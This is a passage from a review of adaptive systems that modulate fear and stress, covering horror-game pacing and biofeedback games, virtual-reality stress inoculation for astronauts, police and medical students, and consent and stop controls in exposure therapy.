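| Build-up | Sends wandering zombies, mobs and special zombies | When intensity crosses a peak threshold |
| Peak | Keeps up the full threat | After 3 to 5 seconds |
| Fade | Cuts new threats to a minimum | When intensity has dropped out of the peak range |
| Quiet | Keeps new threats to a minimum | After 30 to 45 seconds, or when the team has gone far enough towards the next safe room |

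The fade is there because players still have to fight the zombies that have already arrived. Without it, the end of the battle could use up the whole quiet period.

The Director acts on the highest of the four estimates, so everyone gets a rest even if only one player is in serious trouble. If it used the average, the other players' lower estimates could offset that player's high one.

The peak threshold is a response ceiling, although it is based on events in the game and not on measured distress. Booth's rule is "If intensity is too high, remove major threats for awhile." Valve limited intensity to make the game more entertaining. Booth's reasons are that constant combat tires players and long inactivity bores them, so a game that aims for the most drama over an evening has to include quiet periods.

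The threshold is an incomplete safeguard because it stops new threats but does not cap how intense the current fight can get. Special zombies that are already nearby may attack during the quiet period. The strongest enemies, the Tank and the Witch, are exempt because leaving them out would change the pacing too much. The estimate also does not account for differences between people, so a nervous beginner and a bored expert with the same injuries get the same score. If a player stood terrified in an empty corridor, their score would gradually fall to zero, and the Director would start building up the intensity again.

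In a second talk, *Replayable Cooperative Game Design*, Booth (2009) calls the estimate "crude" but says that the pacing works. His evidence is that the game sold more than 2.5 million copies in six months and won over 40 awards, which shows that people liked the game as a whole. Valve would have had to compare players with the quiet periods switched on and off to find out what the pacing contributed, and ask players whether it spared them unwanted distress.

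### Games that read the player's body

In 2007, before *Left 4 Dead* came out, Andrew Dekker and Erik Champion modified the shooter *Half-Life 2* so that signals from sensors clipped to the player's fingers changed the screen effects, shook the picture and created new places for zombies to appear. A comparison group wore the sensors but played a version that ignored them. The results suggested that the signals could strengthen the feeling of horror, which was the aim, but the experiment did not try to protect players from too much of it.

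Later games differ in whether they give a stressed player more trouble or less. The last row below is a version of *Flappy Bird*, an arcade game in which a bird flies through gaps between pillars. It is included, although it isn't a horror game, because it adapts in the opposite direction to the others.

| Game | What it senses | What happens when stress rises |
|---|---|---|
| *Nevermind* (2015) | Heart activity, skin conductance, facial expression | Obstacles appear, such as static that hides the scene |
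| *Caroline* (2022) | Heart rate | The game gets harder |
| *Code: Terror* (2025) | Heart rate and sound level | Zombies speed up, hands shake, the screen darkens |
| *Flappy Bird* version (2025) | Heart rate | The pillars slow down |

### Making a frightened player's game harder

MIT Technology Review's *Keep Calm and Play On* (2015) describes a scene in *Nevermind* in which the player is trapped in an oven and can escape only by taking a deep breath and relaxing. Static fills the screen if the player becomes jumpy and clears when they calm down. *Nevermind* is meant to teach people to manage stress outside the game as well.

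Designers call this approach "relax to win". It is a positive feedback loop, because stress makes the game harder and a harder game can cause more stress. Suppose a player's stress would settle at 30 out of 100 if the game did not react. If every point of stress makes the game hard enough to add another half a point, stress climbs from 30 to 45, then to 52.5, and levels off at 60. The general formula is

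final stress = starting stress / (1 − *g*)

where *g* is the stress that each point adds. With *g* at 0.9, the formula gives 300, far off the scale, so stress would keep climbing until the game reached its hardest setting. If the game instead became easier by the same half a point, stress would settle at 30 / (1 + 0.5) = 20.

The formula leaves out the player's efforts to calm down, which relax-to-win games depend on. In these games, players have to regulate their own fear, a job done by the controller in systems that hold fear at a target level. Someone who is good at calming down soon gets an easier game, while someone who panics gets a harder one and has to calm down under worse conditions. Stress inoculation training addresses this problem by teaching coping skills first. A game could do the same with a breathing exercise before the first monster, and could start becoming less intense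 if the player had not calmed down after, say, two minutes.

In principle, a designer can make a horror game harder without making it more frightening, because an obstacle like *Nevermind*'s static isn't necessarily frightening. But losing sight of the room may well be frightening in itself.

### What the player studies found

In *Keep Calm and Aim for the Head*, Moschovitis and Denisova (2022) compared a version of *Caroline* that responded to players' heart rate with one that did not. Players felt more motivated in the adaptive version. Of the four kinds of challenge the researchers measured, only the challenge of making decisions differed between versions. Emotional challenge did not, so the study gives little reason to think adaptation made the game more or less upsetting.

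*Evaluating Player Stress and Motivation Through Biofeedback-Controlled Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2025) reports a test of *Code: Terror*, a game made at Duzce University in Turkey. The paper wrongly states that decision-making challenge did not change in the *Caroline* study. It also gives an older game as an example of the relax-to-win idea, although that game did the reverse by becoming easier for anxious players.

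In *Code: Terror*, the player explores a forest and an abandoned mansion full of zombies while a smartwatch feeds the game a stress score from 0 to 100. The zombies' speed follows the formula

speed = base speed × (1 + stress / 20)

At a stress score of 20, the zombies move twice as fast as they would for a perfectly calm player, and at 100 they move six times as fast. A shout widens the zombies' field of view and lets them see further. The screen shakes up to ten times as fast, and a heartbeat grows louder with the player's stress.

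Each setting has a maximum, which gives the game a stimulus ceiling. This matters a good deal in a positive feedback loop. But the maximums are the same for everyone, and the stress score does not account for a person's resting heart rate. The score also relies on about one second of heart data, far too short to measure heart rate variability.

Half of the 40 participants played the adaptive version, and the other half played a fixed version first and then the adaptive one. The adaptive version scored higher for motivation and challenge. Players also gave it higher average ratings for pressure and tension in the comparison between the two groups.

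The comparison was unfair, however, because the fixed version kept every setting at its minimum. The adaptive version was always at least as hard, with more shaking and a louder heartbeat, and players may have preferred it for that reason, whether or not it followed their stress. A fairer comparison would adapt the game to a recording of someone else's stress, so that the settings varied in a similar way but did not respond to the player's own body.

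The paper also reports that adaptation reduced physiological arousal. However, the half of the players who tried both versions always played the adaptive one second, after a ten-minute break, when they already knew the mansion. Eight of these 20 players finished the game the first time and 13 the second, although the adaptive version was at least as hard. Familiarity with the game could also have lowered their arousal. The paper suggests that such systems could support medical decisions about stress, but it did not test whether playing helped anyone handle stress outside the game.

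### Easing off, and adapting in secret

In *Can You Keep Calm?*, Hossan, Tasnim and Eishita (2025) tested the *Flappy Bird* version on 25 people. When a player's heart rate rose more than 5 beats a minute above its starting level, the pillars slowed by 30 per cent. A safety rule for a horror game would need to reduce intensity in a similar way.

Players found the adaptive levels easier to control and reported better moods, but only those levels displayed a score, which may have contributed. The difference in how much heart rate rose was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the threshold of 5 beats arbitrarily, and in a horror game the first effective scare would probably trigger it. A horror designer would need to set a higher threshold or let fear last for a while before easing off, as the AI Director does.

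*Vanish*, a horror game from the University of Porto, was designed to test whether players should notice the adaptation. Torres (2013) objects in *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* that relax-to-win games make players control normally unconscious reactions, so that the player adapts to the game. Torres wanted the game to adapt to the player as well. In one version of *Vanish*, body signals changed things players could see, such as their character's speed. In another, they changed things players could not easily detect, such as the map's layout and the behaviour of the creature hunting them.

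According to the *Code: Terror* paper, a later version of *Vanish* used skin conductance and tried to balance periods of stress and relaxation, so it could raise or lower the stress on a frightened player depending on what had come before. Hidden changes keep players immersed, but they also make it hard to notice when the game has misread a reaction. Players who see zombies speed up whenever their heart rate rises can take off the watch that measures it, but they get no such clue when the game gradually fills the map with dead ends.

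Games can also sense stress without players noticing. Boccignone, Borghese and colleagues (2023) built StrEx, which estimates a player's stress from the movements of the headset and hand controllers and adjusts how stressful the game is. They tested it on a purpose-built virtual reality horror game. StrEx needs no electrodes, so a studio could add a similar system to an existing virtual reality game with an update, and players would know about it only if the studio told them.

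### Settings, warnings and age ratings

Most horror games don't measure players' physical responses, and their safeguards are settings and labels. The survival game *Grounded* has an arachnophobia slider that removes the spiders' legs and other features step by step until only floating blobs remain. *SOMA*, an underwater horror game, has a safe mode in which the monsters still appear but can't kill the player. Both settings let players limit the intensity of the stimulus themselves. They need no sensors, and players can change them without explaining why.

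A slider still depends on the designer's guess about what makes a spider frightening, and Eder's picture ratings suggest that such guesses can be wrong. A player who fears the way spiders move might get little relief from a legless spider that still scuttles. Separate controls for appearance, movement and sound would help more players, and a preview in the menu would let them check the result before they encounter the spider in the game.

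Rest areas limit how long the tension lasts. Each stretch of *Left 4 Dead* starts and ends in a safe room, where the team can recover. Safe rooms do not depend on an estimate of the players' intensity, as the Director's quiet periods do, so they still work when that estimate is wrong.

Warnings and ratings work before play begins. In Europe, the PEGI system gives each game a minimum age and labels games for fear or horror. These labels matter because frightening play is normal in childhood. Dolan describes a survey of 1,600 Danish parents in which 93 per cent of children aged 1 to 17 enjoyed at least one activity that was both scary and fun. Adolescents tended to get their scares from films, games and online content.

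Headset stores have another reason to warn people, because a virtual monster can seem to stand in the same room. Meta's store for its Quest headsets has used the labels comfortable, moderate and intense, but these mainly concern motion and disorientation. A game in which the player sits still while something crawls towards them could count as comfortable. A separate label for fear would help, as would a note on whether a game monitors the player's body and whether it gets harder when the player is stressed.

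Adaptive games also make ratings less reliable. A reviewer who stays calm through *Code: Terror* sees slow zombies and a steady picture, while a frightened 16-year-old sees fast zombies. Ratings bodies could ask studios to submit footage with every setting at its maximum. But a game that used generative AI to invent new monsters during play would have no fixed worst case to film, so the studio would have to limit what the generator could produce and test that limit.

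The experiments on *Caroline*, *Code: Terror* and the *Flappy Bird* version measured motivation, challenge and mood during or soon after play, but none tested whether a safeguard reduces harm. To test an arachnophobia mode directly, researchers would randomly assign people who fear spiders to play a game with or without it, then compare their distress, how many quit and how they slept that night. They would also need to record whether people with the mode chose to play longer or tried more frightening games, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

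### Who gains from more fear

A studio's interests partly match the player's, because people who feel overwhelmed may stop playing. Booth explains that Valve wanted *Left 4 Dead* to be replayable because a lasting community brings continuing sales. That gave Valve a commercial reason to include quiet periods. The interests match less closely for a short game that people buy once, and even less when the studio also wants an audience.

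*Pilgrim of Darkness*, a horror game for up to four players, becomes more dangerous as a player's stress rises. *Left 4 Dead* also reacts to whichever player is worst off, but it gives the team a rest. Pulsoid, whose software connects the heart monitor to *Pilgrim of Darkness*, promotes the game as perfect for streaming on Twitch and YouTube because one person's panic can make things harder for the whole team. Viewers and the studio can benefit from a reaction that the frightened player would rather have avoided. A streamer who earns money from those reactions has a reason to leave the intensity high.

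Players can usually quit without losing a treatment or a job, a protection that patients and trainees often lack. This makes a high level of fear easier to justify in a game than in a clinic. But a jump scare is over in a second, before the player can decide to quit, and taking off a headset takes longer than looking away from a screen.

In a team game, leaving can also let down friends. *Left 4 Dead* has a "Take a Break" option, which hands the player's character over to the computer so that the others can carry on. Booth calls the ability to drop in and out "incredibly valuable" for the game. It also lets a frightened player stop for a few minutes and return when ready, without leaving the team a member short.

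## How stress training sets its level

Stress training is too intense once trainees can no longer do the task or use their coping skills, even if they could bear more distress. Horror players can stop when a game is no longer fun, but trainees are preparing for work they will have to continue under pressure. For example, a doctor has to find the right drug while alarms sound, and a police officer has to tell a phone from a gun.

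### Performance as a limit

Stress takes up attention that trainees need for the task. *Training for Stressful Operations using Adaptive Systems* (Finseth, Dorneich and colleagues, 2021) reports that stress training works better when trainees experience success, and that people who expect to fail may perform worse or become helpless. A fall in performance is therefore a reason to reduce the stress. Exposure therapy rarely provides this signal, because a patient looking at a spider usually isn't performing a task that can be scored.

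Performance is also harder to fake than a rating. Finseth and colleagues note that trainees may hide their stress from colleagues and superiors. But scores can fall because someone is tired, bored or never learned the procedure, and they can hold up while someone is in severe distress. An instructor or a controller needs to look at performance and distress together:

| Performance | Distress | Reasonable response |
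|---|---|---|
| Holds up | Low | Raise the stress by one level |
| Holds up | High but bearable | Stay at this level and practise coping |
| Falls | High | Ease off, then practise coping at the lower level |
| Falls | Low | Check for fatigue or boredom, or teach the task again |

No study here tested these rules together. The second row also needs an upper limit, because some people will keep performing well even after their distress exceeds the level they agreed to.

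### The older evidence

*The effect of stress inoculation training on anxiety and performance* (Saunders and colleagues, 1996), a meta-analysis that is the usual starting point for evidence on this training, pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. It found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. The effect, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.51 for anxiety about performing, 0.37 for general anxiety at the time and 0.30 for performance itself. The training therefore had a larger effect on anxiety than on performance, where it accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation.

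The studies tested whole programmes that both taught coping skills and exposed people to stress, so their combined result can't show how much the stress contributed or what level worked best. The result also predates training that adapts to live body signals.

Later studies give some support for practising under pressure. *Preparing The Heart for Duty* (Michela, van Peer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which police officers who practised shooting under pressure became better at it. Trpkovici and colleagues describe a six-week virtual reality programme, with five sessions a week, that reduced competition anxiety in ten table tennis players aged 13 to 15. That group was small, and a table tennis match is very different from an emergency.

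### A test that keeps people failing

IMVEST, a virtual reality stress test from Lausanne, Switzerland, shows how software can control performance directly. Rodrigues, Studer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *IMVEST, an immersive multimodal virtual environment stress test for humans*. They built it to cause stress for research, not to train anyone. The participant stands in a virtual room with 15 floor tiles and has to judge quickly whether sums are correct. Each wrong or late answer blows up a random tile, and the participant can fall through the hole.

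The controller uses the last five answers and ignores the body:

- If more than 60 per cent are right, it shows the next sum for 0.06 seconds less.
- If fewer than 40 per cent are right, it shows the next sum for 0.06 seconds more.
- Otherwise it changes nothing.

The test speeds up after four right answers out of five and slows down after one or none. Each sum is shown for 2.5 seconds at first. This time can fall to 1 second but rise only to about 3, so the software can make the test much harder but only slightly easier. Someone who froze and stopped answering would get about half a second more per sum, and the floor would keep exploding.

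The software also deceives participants. It displays a made-up average score of 63 per cent for other participants, just above the range where it keeps the participant's real score. It marks 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong, and halfway through it displays a message saying the participant has done too badly and must start again.

Rodrigues and colleagues randomly assigned 118 men to the ten-minute test (57) or to easy sums in a virtual garden (61). The test group had a larger rise in cortisol, faster heart rates and breathing, and more skin conductance responses. The difference between the groups shrank in the second quarter of the test and grew again after the false announcement. No group took a version with fixed difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show what adjusting the difficulty added.

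Performance and bodily stress were mostly unrelated, and cortisol did not correlate with any measure of how people answered or moved. This is a good reason to set separate limits for performance and distress.

A trainer could use the same kind of controller with a higher target, such as 80 per cent, so that trainees mostly succeed. Five answers would then be too few to judge by, because someone whose true accuracy is 80 per cent will get three or fewer right about 26 per cent of the time by chance. Over 20 answers, the chance of scoring 60 per cent or less drops to about 3 per cent. But 20 sums take about 80 seconds at IMVEST's pace, and a medical emergency may contain only a few decisions that software can score. A performance limit therefore works best in tasks with frequent, clear answers, and in other tasks an instructor has to judge.

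### Fire on a virtual space station

The most developed adaptive trainer comes from Iowa State University. *Adaptive virtual reality stress training for spaceflight emergency procedures* (Finseth, 2021) describes four studies that led up to it. In an early one, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Graduated Stress Exposure in Virtual Spaceflight Hazard Training* (Finseth and Anderson, 2018), 20 people looked for a fire on a virtual International Space Station. Half of them practised in light smoke first, and Finseth reports that this helped them relax when they met a more stressful version.

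The finished system varies smoke, alarms and flickering lights, which make the scene more stressful without changing the steps of the fire procedure. Sensors record heart activity, blood pressure and skin conductance, among other signals, and a classifier trained on the individual estimates whether their stress is low, medium or high. The controller works as follows:

1. It waits a minute at the start, so that the body's response can settle.
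2. It can then make a change every 30 seconds, but only if the classifier has been more than 70 per cent sure of the stress level for two 30-second windows in a row.
3. It never goes above the level of stressors set for that session. Over the five sessions, this ceiling rises from low to medium, medium, high and high.

The second rule prevents needless changes, but it also makes a trainee in serious trouble wait up to a minute for relief. The third rule is a stimulus ceiling. Finseth and colleagues included it partly because a disconnected sensor could make an overwhelmed trainee look calm. The ceiling keeps that error from raising the smoke above the level the session's plan allows.

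Training the classifier may also expose people to strong stress too early. *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025) lists three calibration trials before the five training sessions. In the team's earlier experiment with 41 people, the three trials used low, medium and high stress. If the later calibration used the same levels, trainees faced the thickest smoke before their gradual training began.

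Finseth, Dorneich and colleagues tested the system on 65 healthy people in three groups (*Virtual Reality Adaptive Training for Personalized Stress Inoculation*, 2024). One group trained without added stress, one with stress that rose on a fixed schedule, and one with the adaptive version. An earlier report, *The effectiveness of adaptive training for stress inoculation* (2021), appears to cover the same trial but gives 57 people in groups of 18 to 20 and describes the first group's training as constant low-level stress.

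| Measure over the training | No added stress | Fixed schedule | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | No change | No change | Fell |
| Task engagement | No significant change reported | Fell | Rose |
| Distress | No trend reported | Tended to fall | Tended to fall |
| Worry and anxiety | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The researchers conclude that the adaptive version reduced stress more, but the advantage is modest. Worry and anxiety fell in every group, including the one that had little or no stress to get used to. Also, a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differed from each other.

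The ceiling may explain part of the result. The adaptive group could get less smoke than the fixed group, but not more. If the controller cleared some smoke for people who were struggling, their hearts may have slowed because the scene was easier. A fair comparison would put everyone through the same severe fire at the end, and preferably again some months later.

### Police training with live readings

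In the European project SHOTPROS, the trainer controls the stress level. The software estimates each officer's stress from heart rate variability and shows it in one of four colours, from normal to very high. The trainer watches the scene from above and can add or remove a stressor, such as an aggressive dog, at any moment. Polizei NRW, the police force of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, quotes one of its training researchers on why trainers should often lower the stress again: "If you panic, you won't learn anything."

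*Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives* reports that such a dashboard gave trainers information they could act on. This suggests that trainers find it useful, but doesn't show whether officers do better on the street. *A Psychophysiological Model of Firearms Training in Police Officers* uses recordings from ten officers to propose adjusting the difficulty automatically in response to body signals.

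Michela and colleagues tested an automatic loop on 109 Dutch police trainers. In their game, zombies approach through a car park, and the player has to shoot the hostile ones and spare the rest. A chest strap measures how much the time between heartbeats changes as the player breathes. Slow, deep breathing makes the changes larger, and the game rewards it with a wider view:

view score = heart rate variability in milliseconds / 100, up to a maximum of 1

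At a score of 0, the player can see only the zombies straight ahead. The feedback uses the relax-to-win design found in horror games. The trained group averaged about 40 milliseconds in its first session, when the feedback was off, which would have given a score of 0.4 against the target of 100. The researchers could lower that target for an individual. The group did a short breathing practice at a laptop before its first session with feedback.

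The 57 people in the trained group played nine sessions over about a month, alternating between feedback and no feedback, while the others played once without it. Heart rate variability in the trained group rose by 32 per cent between the first session and the last. The feedback seems to have caused at least the initial rise. In the second session, players who already had feedback averaged 60 milliseconds, while those who did not yet have it averaged 38.

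Afterwards, everyone stood with a real-weight gun in front of a screen on which a man described as violent pulled out a phone. Heart rate variability was again higher in the trained group, at 59 milliseconds against 44, so the breathing skill carried over to a task outside the headset. But 43 per cent of the trained group shot the man, compared with 40 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and one decision per person is a crude test. Still, the result shows why success should be measured by better decisions rather than by a calmer body.

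The trainers rated the game only mildly stressful, at 3.5 out of 7, although their heart rates rose by about 13 beats a minute in the first session. Physical effort caused some of that increase. Michela and colleagues also cite earlier findings that police officers underreport stress, which would make ratings alone a weak safety limit for this group.

### Medical students and a rare emergency

Malignant hyperthermia is a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia, so rare that most doctors can practise treating it only in a simulation. In *Combining stress inoculation with virtual reality simulation training of malignant hyperthermia*, Blanchard, Trost and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 28 medical students at the University of Alabama at Birmingham to practise in quiet or with distracting sounds, such as machine alarms and unrelated conversations. They analysed data from 27 of the students. The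 distractions were moderate in the first practice round and strong in the second. Both groups then took a test with strong distractions.

Every student in the stress group heard the same planned sequence of noise, with no controller to adjust it. After the test, students who had practised in quiet felt more stressed than before it. Those who had practised with noise found the test less stressful than their last practice round and felt more competent.

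Skin conductance in the noise group, however, rose over the whole session, so the students may have felt calmer without being less physiologically aroused. Blanchard and colleagues asked students how competent they felt but did not report how well the students treated the patient. The test also came minutes after the practice and used the same patient and the same kind of noise, so an advantage could simply mean that the students had got used to those conditions.

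### Causing stress and protecting people later

Showing that a simulation causes stress is fairly easy, but some attempts fail. *Examining the applicability of virtual battle space for stress management training* describes an earlier simulated military patrol that added noise, harder tasks and electrical muscle stimulation without producing a significant stress response. Other simulations come close to the stress of a real match or exercise. The athletes tested by Trpkovici and colleagues reported about as much anxiety in a virtual race as in a real match. *Virtual reality training for police officers* reports that 237 Dutch officers had a higher maximum heart rate in real-life exercises than in virtual ones, but they also moved more in the real-life exercises.

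A fall in stress over several sessions is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. Linnig, Seel and colleagues (2025), in *Open TSST VR*, compared a virtual job interview with a virtual task meant to be calm, and found that the calm task also raised cortisol in some people. They suggest that the unfamiliar headset itself may have been stressful. If so, trainees will calm down simply by getting used to it.

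To show that stress training protects people, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained people in a new emergency some time later. Among these studies of adaptive training, the one with the shooting task came closest, and participants' decisions did not improve. *Immersive policing VR that prepares you for the real world* reports clear gaps in the evidence on whether what officers learn in virtual reality lasts and carries over to their work. According to Police1, the American training centre ALERRT still has to study whether virtual attacks keep preparing officers for stress when they are repeated.

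### Signs of harm

One small experiment suggests that exposure without coping practice could make people more sensitive. In *Towards virtual training of emotion regulation* (2014), Bosse, Gerritsen and colleagues had 15 adults rate the emotional intensity of 150 pictures from 1 to 5, twice on the same day. Between ratings, five people sorted the pictures into positive and negative as fast as they could while the pictures grew on the screen. Another five looked at the pictures while calming themselves, for example by reminding themselves that the pictures weren't real. The other five had no training.

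For unpleasant pictures, ratings fell by 0.39 points in the group that practised calming down and rose by 0.11 in the group that sorted. Six months later, the sorting group's average had risen further, from 3.29 at the start to 3.56, while the calming group's was still below its starting level. With five people in each group, one or two unusual people could account for this. The main statistical tests also compared pictures rather than people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the finding fits stress inoculation, in which practising coping is supposed to protect people.

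Much stronger reactions occur at military survival schools, where soldiers go through mock captivity and interrogation. Charles Morgan and colleagues studied American trainees and reported in 2000 that cortisol rose sharply during the training and testosterone fell. In 2001 they reported that 96 per cent of the soldiers had symptoms of dissociation. Special Forces soldiers had fewer symptoms than ordinary infantry.

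Such a course can't use a reaction that nearly everyone has as its trigger for stopping, or almost no one would finish. But a common reaction can still do harm, and it may not help trainees learn. In a 2004 study of more than 500 trainees, Morgan and colleagues found that people were worse at recognising their interrogator a day later if the interrogation had been highly stressful. Soldiers may also forget other parts of the exercise, including what it was meant to teach.

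These studies do not show whether harder training leads to better or worse outcomes. In another 2004 paper, trainees with more of the hormone DHEA-S relative to cortisol reported less dissociation and performed better, but the paper compared individual trainees rather than gentler and harsher courses. Special Forces soldiers may cope better because of their training, or because the selection process removed those who coped badly. To test the effect of harder training, researchers would need to assign similar trainees to different levels of stress and follow them for months, recording their symptoms as well as their performance.

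### What an instructor does that software would have to replace

Survival schools can run such harsh exercises partly because they screen trainees medically, have staff who can halt an exercise, and debrief trainees afterwards. Research teams use milder versions of the same safeguards. Rodrigues and colleagues excluded men with psychiatric, neurological or heart conditions. Blanchard and colleagues had students take off the headset after each round and stand quietly until their bodies returned to the resting state.

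| Safeguard | What an automated system would need |
|---|---|
| Medical screening | Health questions before the first session, and a qualified person to review the answers |
| An instructor who can halt the exercise | A stop that works without sensors, and an automatic stop if the trainee no longer responds |
| Debriefing | An explanation of what happened and why, correction of any deception, and a check the next day |
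| A cap on repetition | A maximum number of attempts that the controller cannot raise |

Halting the exercise is the hardest of the instructor's tasks for software to take over. An instructor can see that a trainee has gone pale, is holding an injured wrist or is following the procedure with a blank stare, and heart rate data would show none of this. Trainees may also be unwilling to stop in front of people who decide on their careers, so an instructor sometimes has to stop for them. Software could detect missed steps and long silences, but it should then call a person, because the cause might be panic, fainting or a dead controller battery.

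Debriefing matters most where the software has deceived people. Someone who leaves IMVEST believing that they did worse than everyone else has learned something false about how they cope under pressure. A recorded message could correct this automatically, but then no one would check whether the person believed it. In a debriefing, an instructor can also point out which coping skill worked, and the trainee can admit to having been frightened.

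Caps on repetition are easy to program, but these studies set theirs for practical reasons. Michela and colleagues settled on nine sessions because improvement in an earlier study had levelled off towards the eighth. This is a sensible basis for a cap, because stress that brings no further improvement is hard to justify. A separate cap should limit repetition within a day. A trainee who fails the same virtual fire exercise three times may mainly be practising mistakes, and an instructor would normally end the session or return to an easier exercise.

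## Consent and the power to stop

An adaptive system determines what a person will experience after they have agreed to take part. In the Alberta study, the software chose each spider based on how the volunteer had reacted to earlier ones, so nobody could have described the series to the volunteers in advance. If the series had been planned, they could have asked about every spider before agreeing.

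### What a person can agree to

A person can still agree to limits on what the software may do. For a system like Alberta's, the agreement could cover four things:

- **The range of content.** The patient looks at pictures of the spiders on an ordinary screen and rules out anything they refuse to face, such as jumping.
- **The stimulus ceiling.** The therapist describes the most intense spider the software may show.
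- **The data.** The patient learns what the sensors record, who sees it, how long the clinic keeps it and whether it will help to choose spiders for other people. A record of what frightens someone most would be useful to anyone who wanted to frighten them again.
- **Who may raise the limit, and when.**

Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application of AI and Extended Reality Technologies*, reviewed 48 studies of mental health treatment and listed opaque algorithms and weak data governance among the ethical risks. Weak data governance is the harder problem for consent, because patients can't agree to a use of their data that the clinic hasn't decided on. Opaque algorithms are less of an obstacle, since a patient can understand that the spider in an exposure session will never jump without understanding reinforcement learning.

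Patients can also help make the content. In the study by Degenhard and colleagues, patients with complex PTSD decided with a therapist which situation to recreate. Some then described it to the developer, who showed them pictures to check the details. These patients knew much more about what they would see than the Alberta volunteers did, but incidental details still set off unplanned reactions. People can agree to content without foreseeing how they will react, so they also need a way to stop.

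### When to ask

The simplest arrangement is to ask for consent once, before the first session. This gives the person time to think and to consult someone else. But it is also when they know least about what they are agreeing to, especially if they have never worn a headset or have always run away from the thing they fear.

Asking for consent again at each step lets the person use what they have learned since first agreeing, and it need not interrupt much. The Alberta spider has 11 increases between its mildest and strongest settings, so software that asked before using each new setting for the first time would ask at most 11 times, however often it changed the spider. But because each question concerns only a small increase over what the person has just managed, someone could say yes 11 times and end up with a spider they would have refused at the start. Saying no also gets harder when a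 therapist is waiting for the answer.

A limit chosen beforehand deals with that drift if nobody can raise it during the session. The patient can lower it at any moment but has to wait until the next session, when they know how they slept, to raise it. The rule also binds the therapist, who may be tempted to push on when a session is going well. It would protect patients like the one called Marc in the study by Degenhard and colleagues, who asked for rapid increases and was then fatigued for days. The drawback is that a patient who is ready for more has to wait, perhaps for a week.

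These arrangements work best together: a limit is set in advance, and the person is asked for consent again before each new level below it. None of the studies of adaptive systems compared the arrangements, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning.

### An exit for someone who is panicking

An exit control lets the person end or weaken the experience at once. Someone in a panic may be unable to find a menu or aim a virtual pointer at a panel, so the exit should take one action, work in every scene and need no confirmation. It should also work regardless of the sensor readings. The person should practise using it while calm, before anything frightening appears, so that they know it works. In therapy for a fear of spiders, a second control that only moves the spider back would help someone who wants less intensity but doesn't want to leave.

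| Exit | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the hand controller | Quick and private | The person drops the controller or forgets which button it is |
| Spoken word | Leaves the hands free | The voice fails, or the software misses a whisper |
| Taking off the headset | Works even if the software has crashed | Straps and electrodes get in the way, and the person may stumble |
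| Observer's halt | Works for someone who can't act | The observer looks away or wants the session to go on |

The spoken stop command should be the word "stop", because people will say it anyway. In a horror game where players shout "stop" at the monsters for fun, the designer can add an unusual word, but the game should still pause and check on anyone who keeps repeating "stop".

A person who has frozen can't use the first three exits. An observer can act for them, and at home an automatic rule can stop the session when they no longer answer. Some industrial robots have a hand-held switch with three positions and move only while the operator holds it in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. A headset could pause in the same way. Holding a switch for 40 minutes would be tiring, though, and might constantly remind the patient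 that something could go wrong.

### Whether an exit blocks learning

Therapists have a serious objection to easy exits, which is that a stop button could act as a safety signal, like a pill carried in the pocket, and weaken the treatment. Relying on the button could be a safety behaviour, meaning something people do to prevent a feared disaster or to feel less afraid, such as sitting near the door.

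Evidence for this comes from Powers, Smits and Telch (2004), *Disentangling the Effects of Safety-Behavior Utilization and Safety-Behavior Availability*, a study of University of Texas students with a marked fear of enclosed spaces. The treatment was to lie in a wooden chamber about the size of a coffin six times, for five minutes each. Some students had three safety aids: they could open a small window with a fan, have the door unlocked after two minutes, or talk to the experimenter by radio. The researchers told one group to use at least one aid and another to use them only if they felt they must. Nobody in the second group used any. A placebo group instead watched flashing lights and listened to ticking sounds that were supposed to relax them.

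| Group | Recovered | Peak fear before and after (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure without aids | 94% | 75 and 7 |
| Aids available but never used | 45% | 75 and 30 |
| Aids used | 44% | 73 and 29 |
| Placebo | 25% | 72 and 35 |
| Waiting list | 0% | 75 and 55 |

Students counted as recovered only if their fear fell reliably, to a level well outside the range for people with claustrophobia. Merely having the aids seemed to halve the recovery rate, and the difference remained two weeks later.

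The groups were small, however, and the 45 per cent was 5 of 11 people. The students also had all the aids at once, so the result can't show whether the door mattered more than the window or the radio. An unlocked door also directly addresses the fear of being trapped without air that people with claustrophobia have, whereas a stop button is less relevant to a fear of being bitten by a spider.

The result also failed to replicate. Sy, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *Failure to replicate the deleterious effects of safety behaviors in exposure therapy*, gave 58 claustrophobic students the same three kinds of exposure. All three groups improved substantially, with no significant difference in how much their fear fell. Students who used the aids gained more confidence in their ability to cope than students without them. Students who took the presence of the aids as a sign of danger tended to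 improve less.

In *The effects of safety behavior availability versus utilization on inhibitory learning*, Kemp, Blakey and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed data from 39 of these students. Those who kept the aids in reserve expected more danger than those who used them, and their expectation fell much more slowly from one exposure to the next. Perhaps an unused aid remains a reminder of the emergency it is for. The analysis left out the group without aids, so it doesn't show whether having no aids would have been better.

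Some experts recommend the "judicious use" of safety behaviours, allowing some of them to make treatment easier to bear. Blakey, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A randomized controlled trial of the judicious use of safety behaviors*, with 60 adults who had a strong fear of spiders. Over four sessions, one group gave up its safety behaviours and the other used them judiciously. Both groups improved a great deal, and they did not differ significantly in outcome or in how tolerable they found the treatment. The trial therefore gave no clear evidence that the safety behaviours did harm or made treatment easier, but with about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference.

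Reviewers have not settled whether safety behaviours hinder exposure therapy. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, judge that safety behaviours tend to interfere with exposure and advise therapists to phase them out as soon as patients are willing. They also cite a meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues that found no strong evidence for either removing or adding them.

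In 1986, Stanley Rachman and colleagues compared two groups of people with agoraphobia. One group stayed in a feared situation until their anxiety fell, while the other could leave and return once they were calm. The two groups improved about equally.

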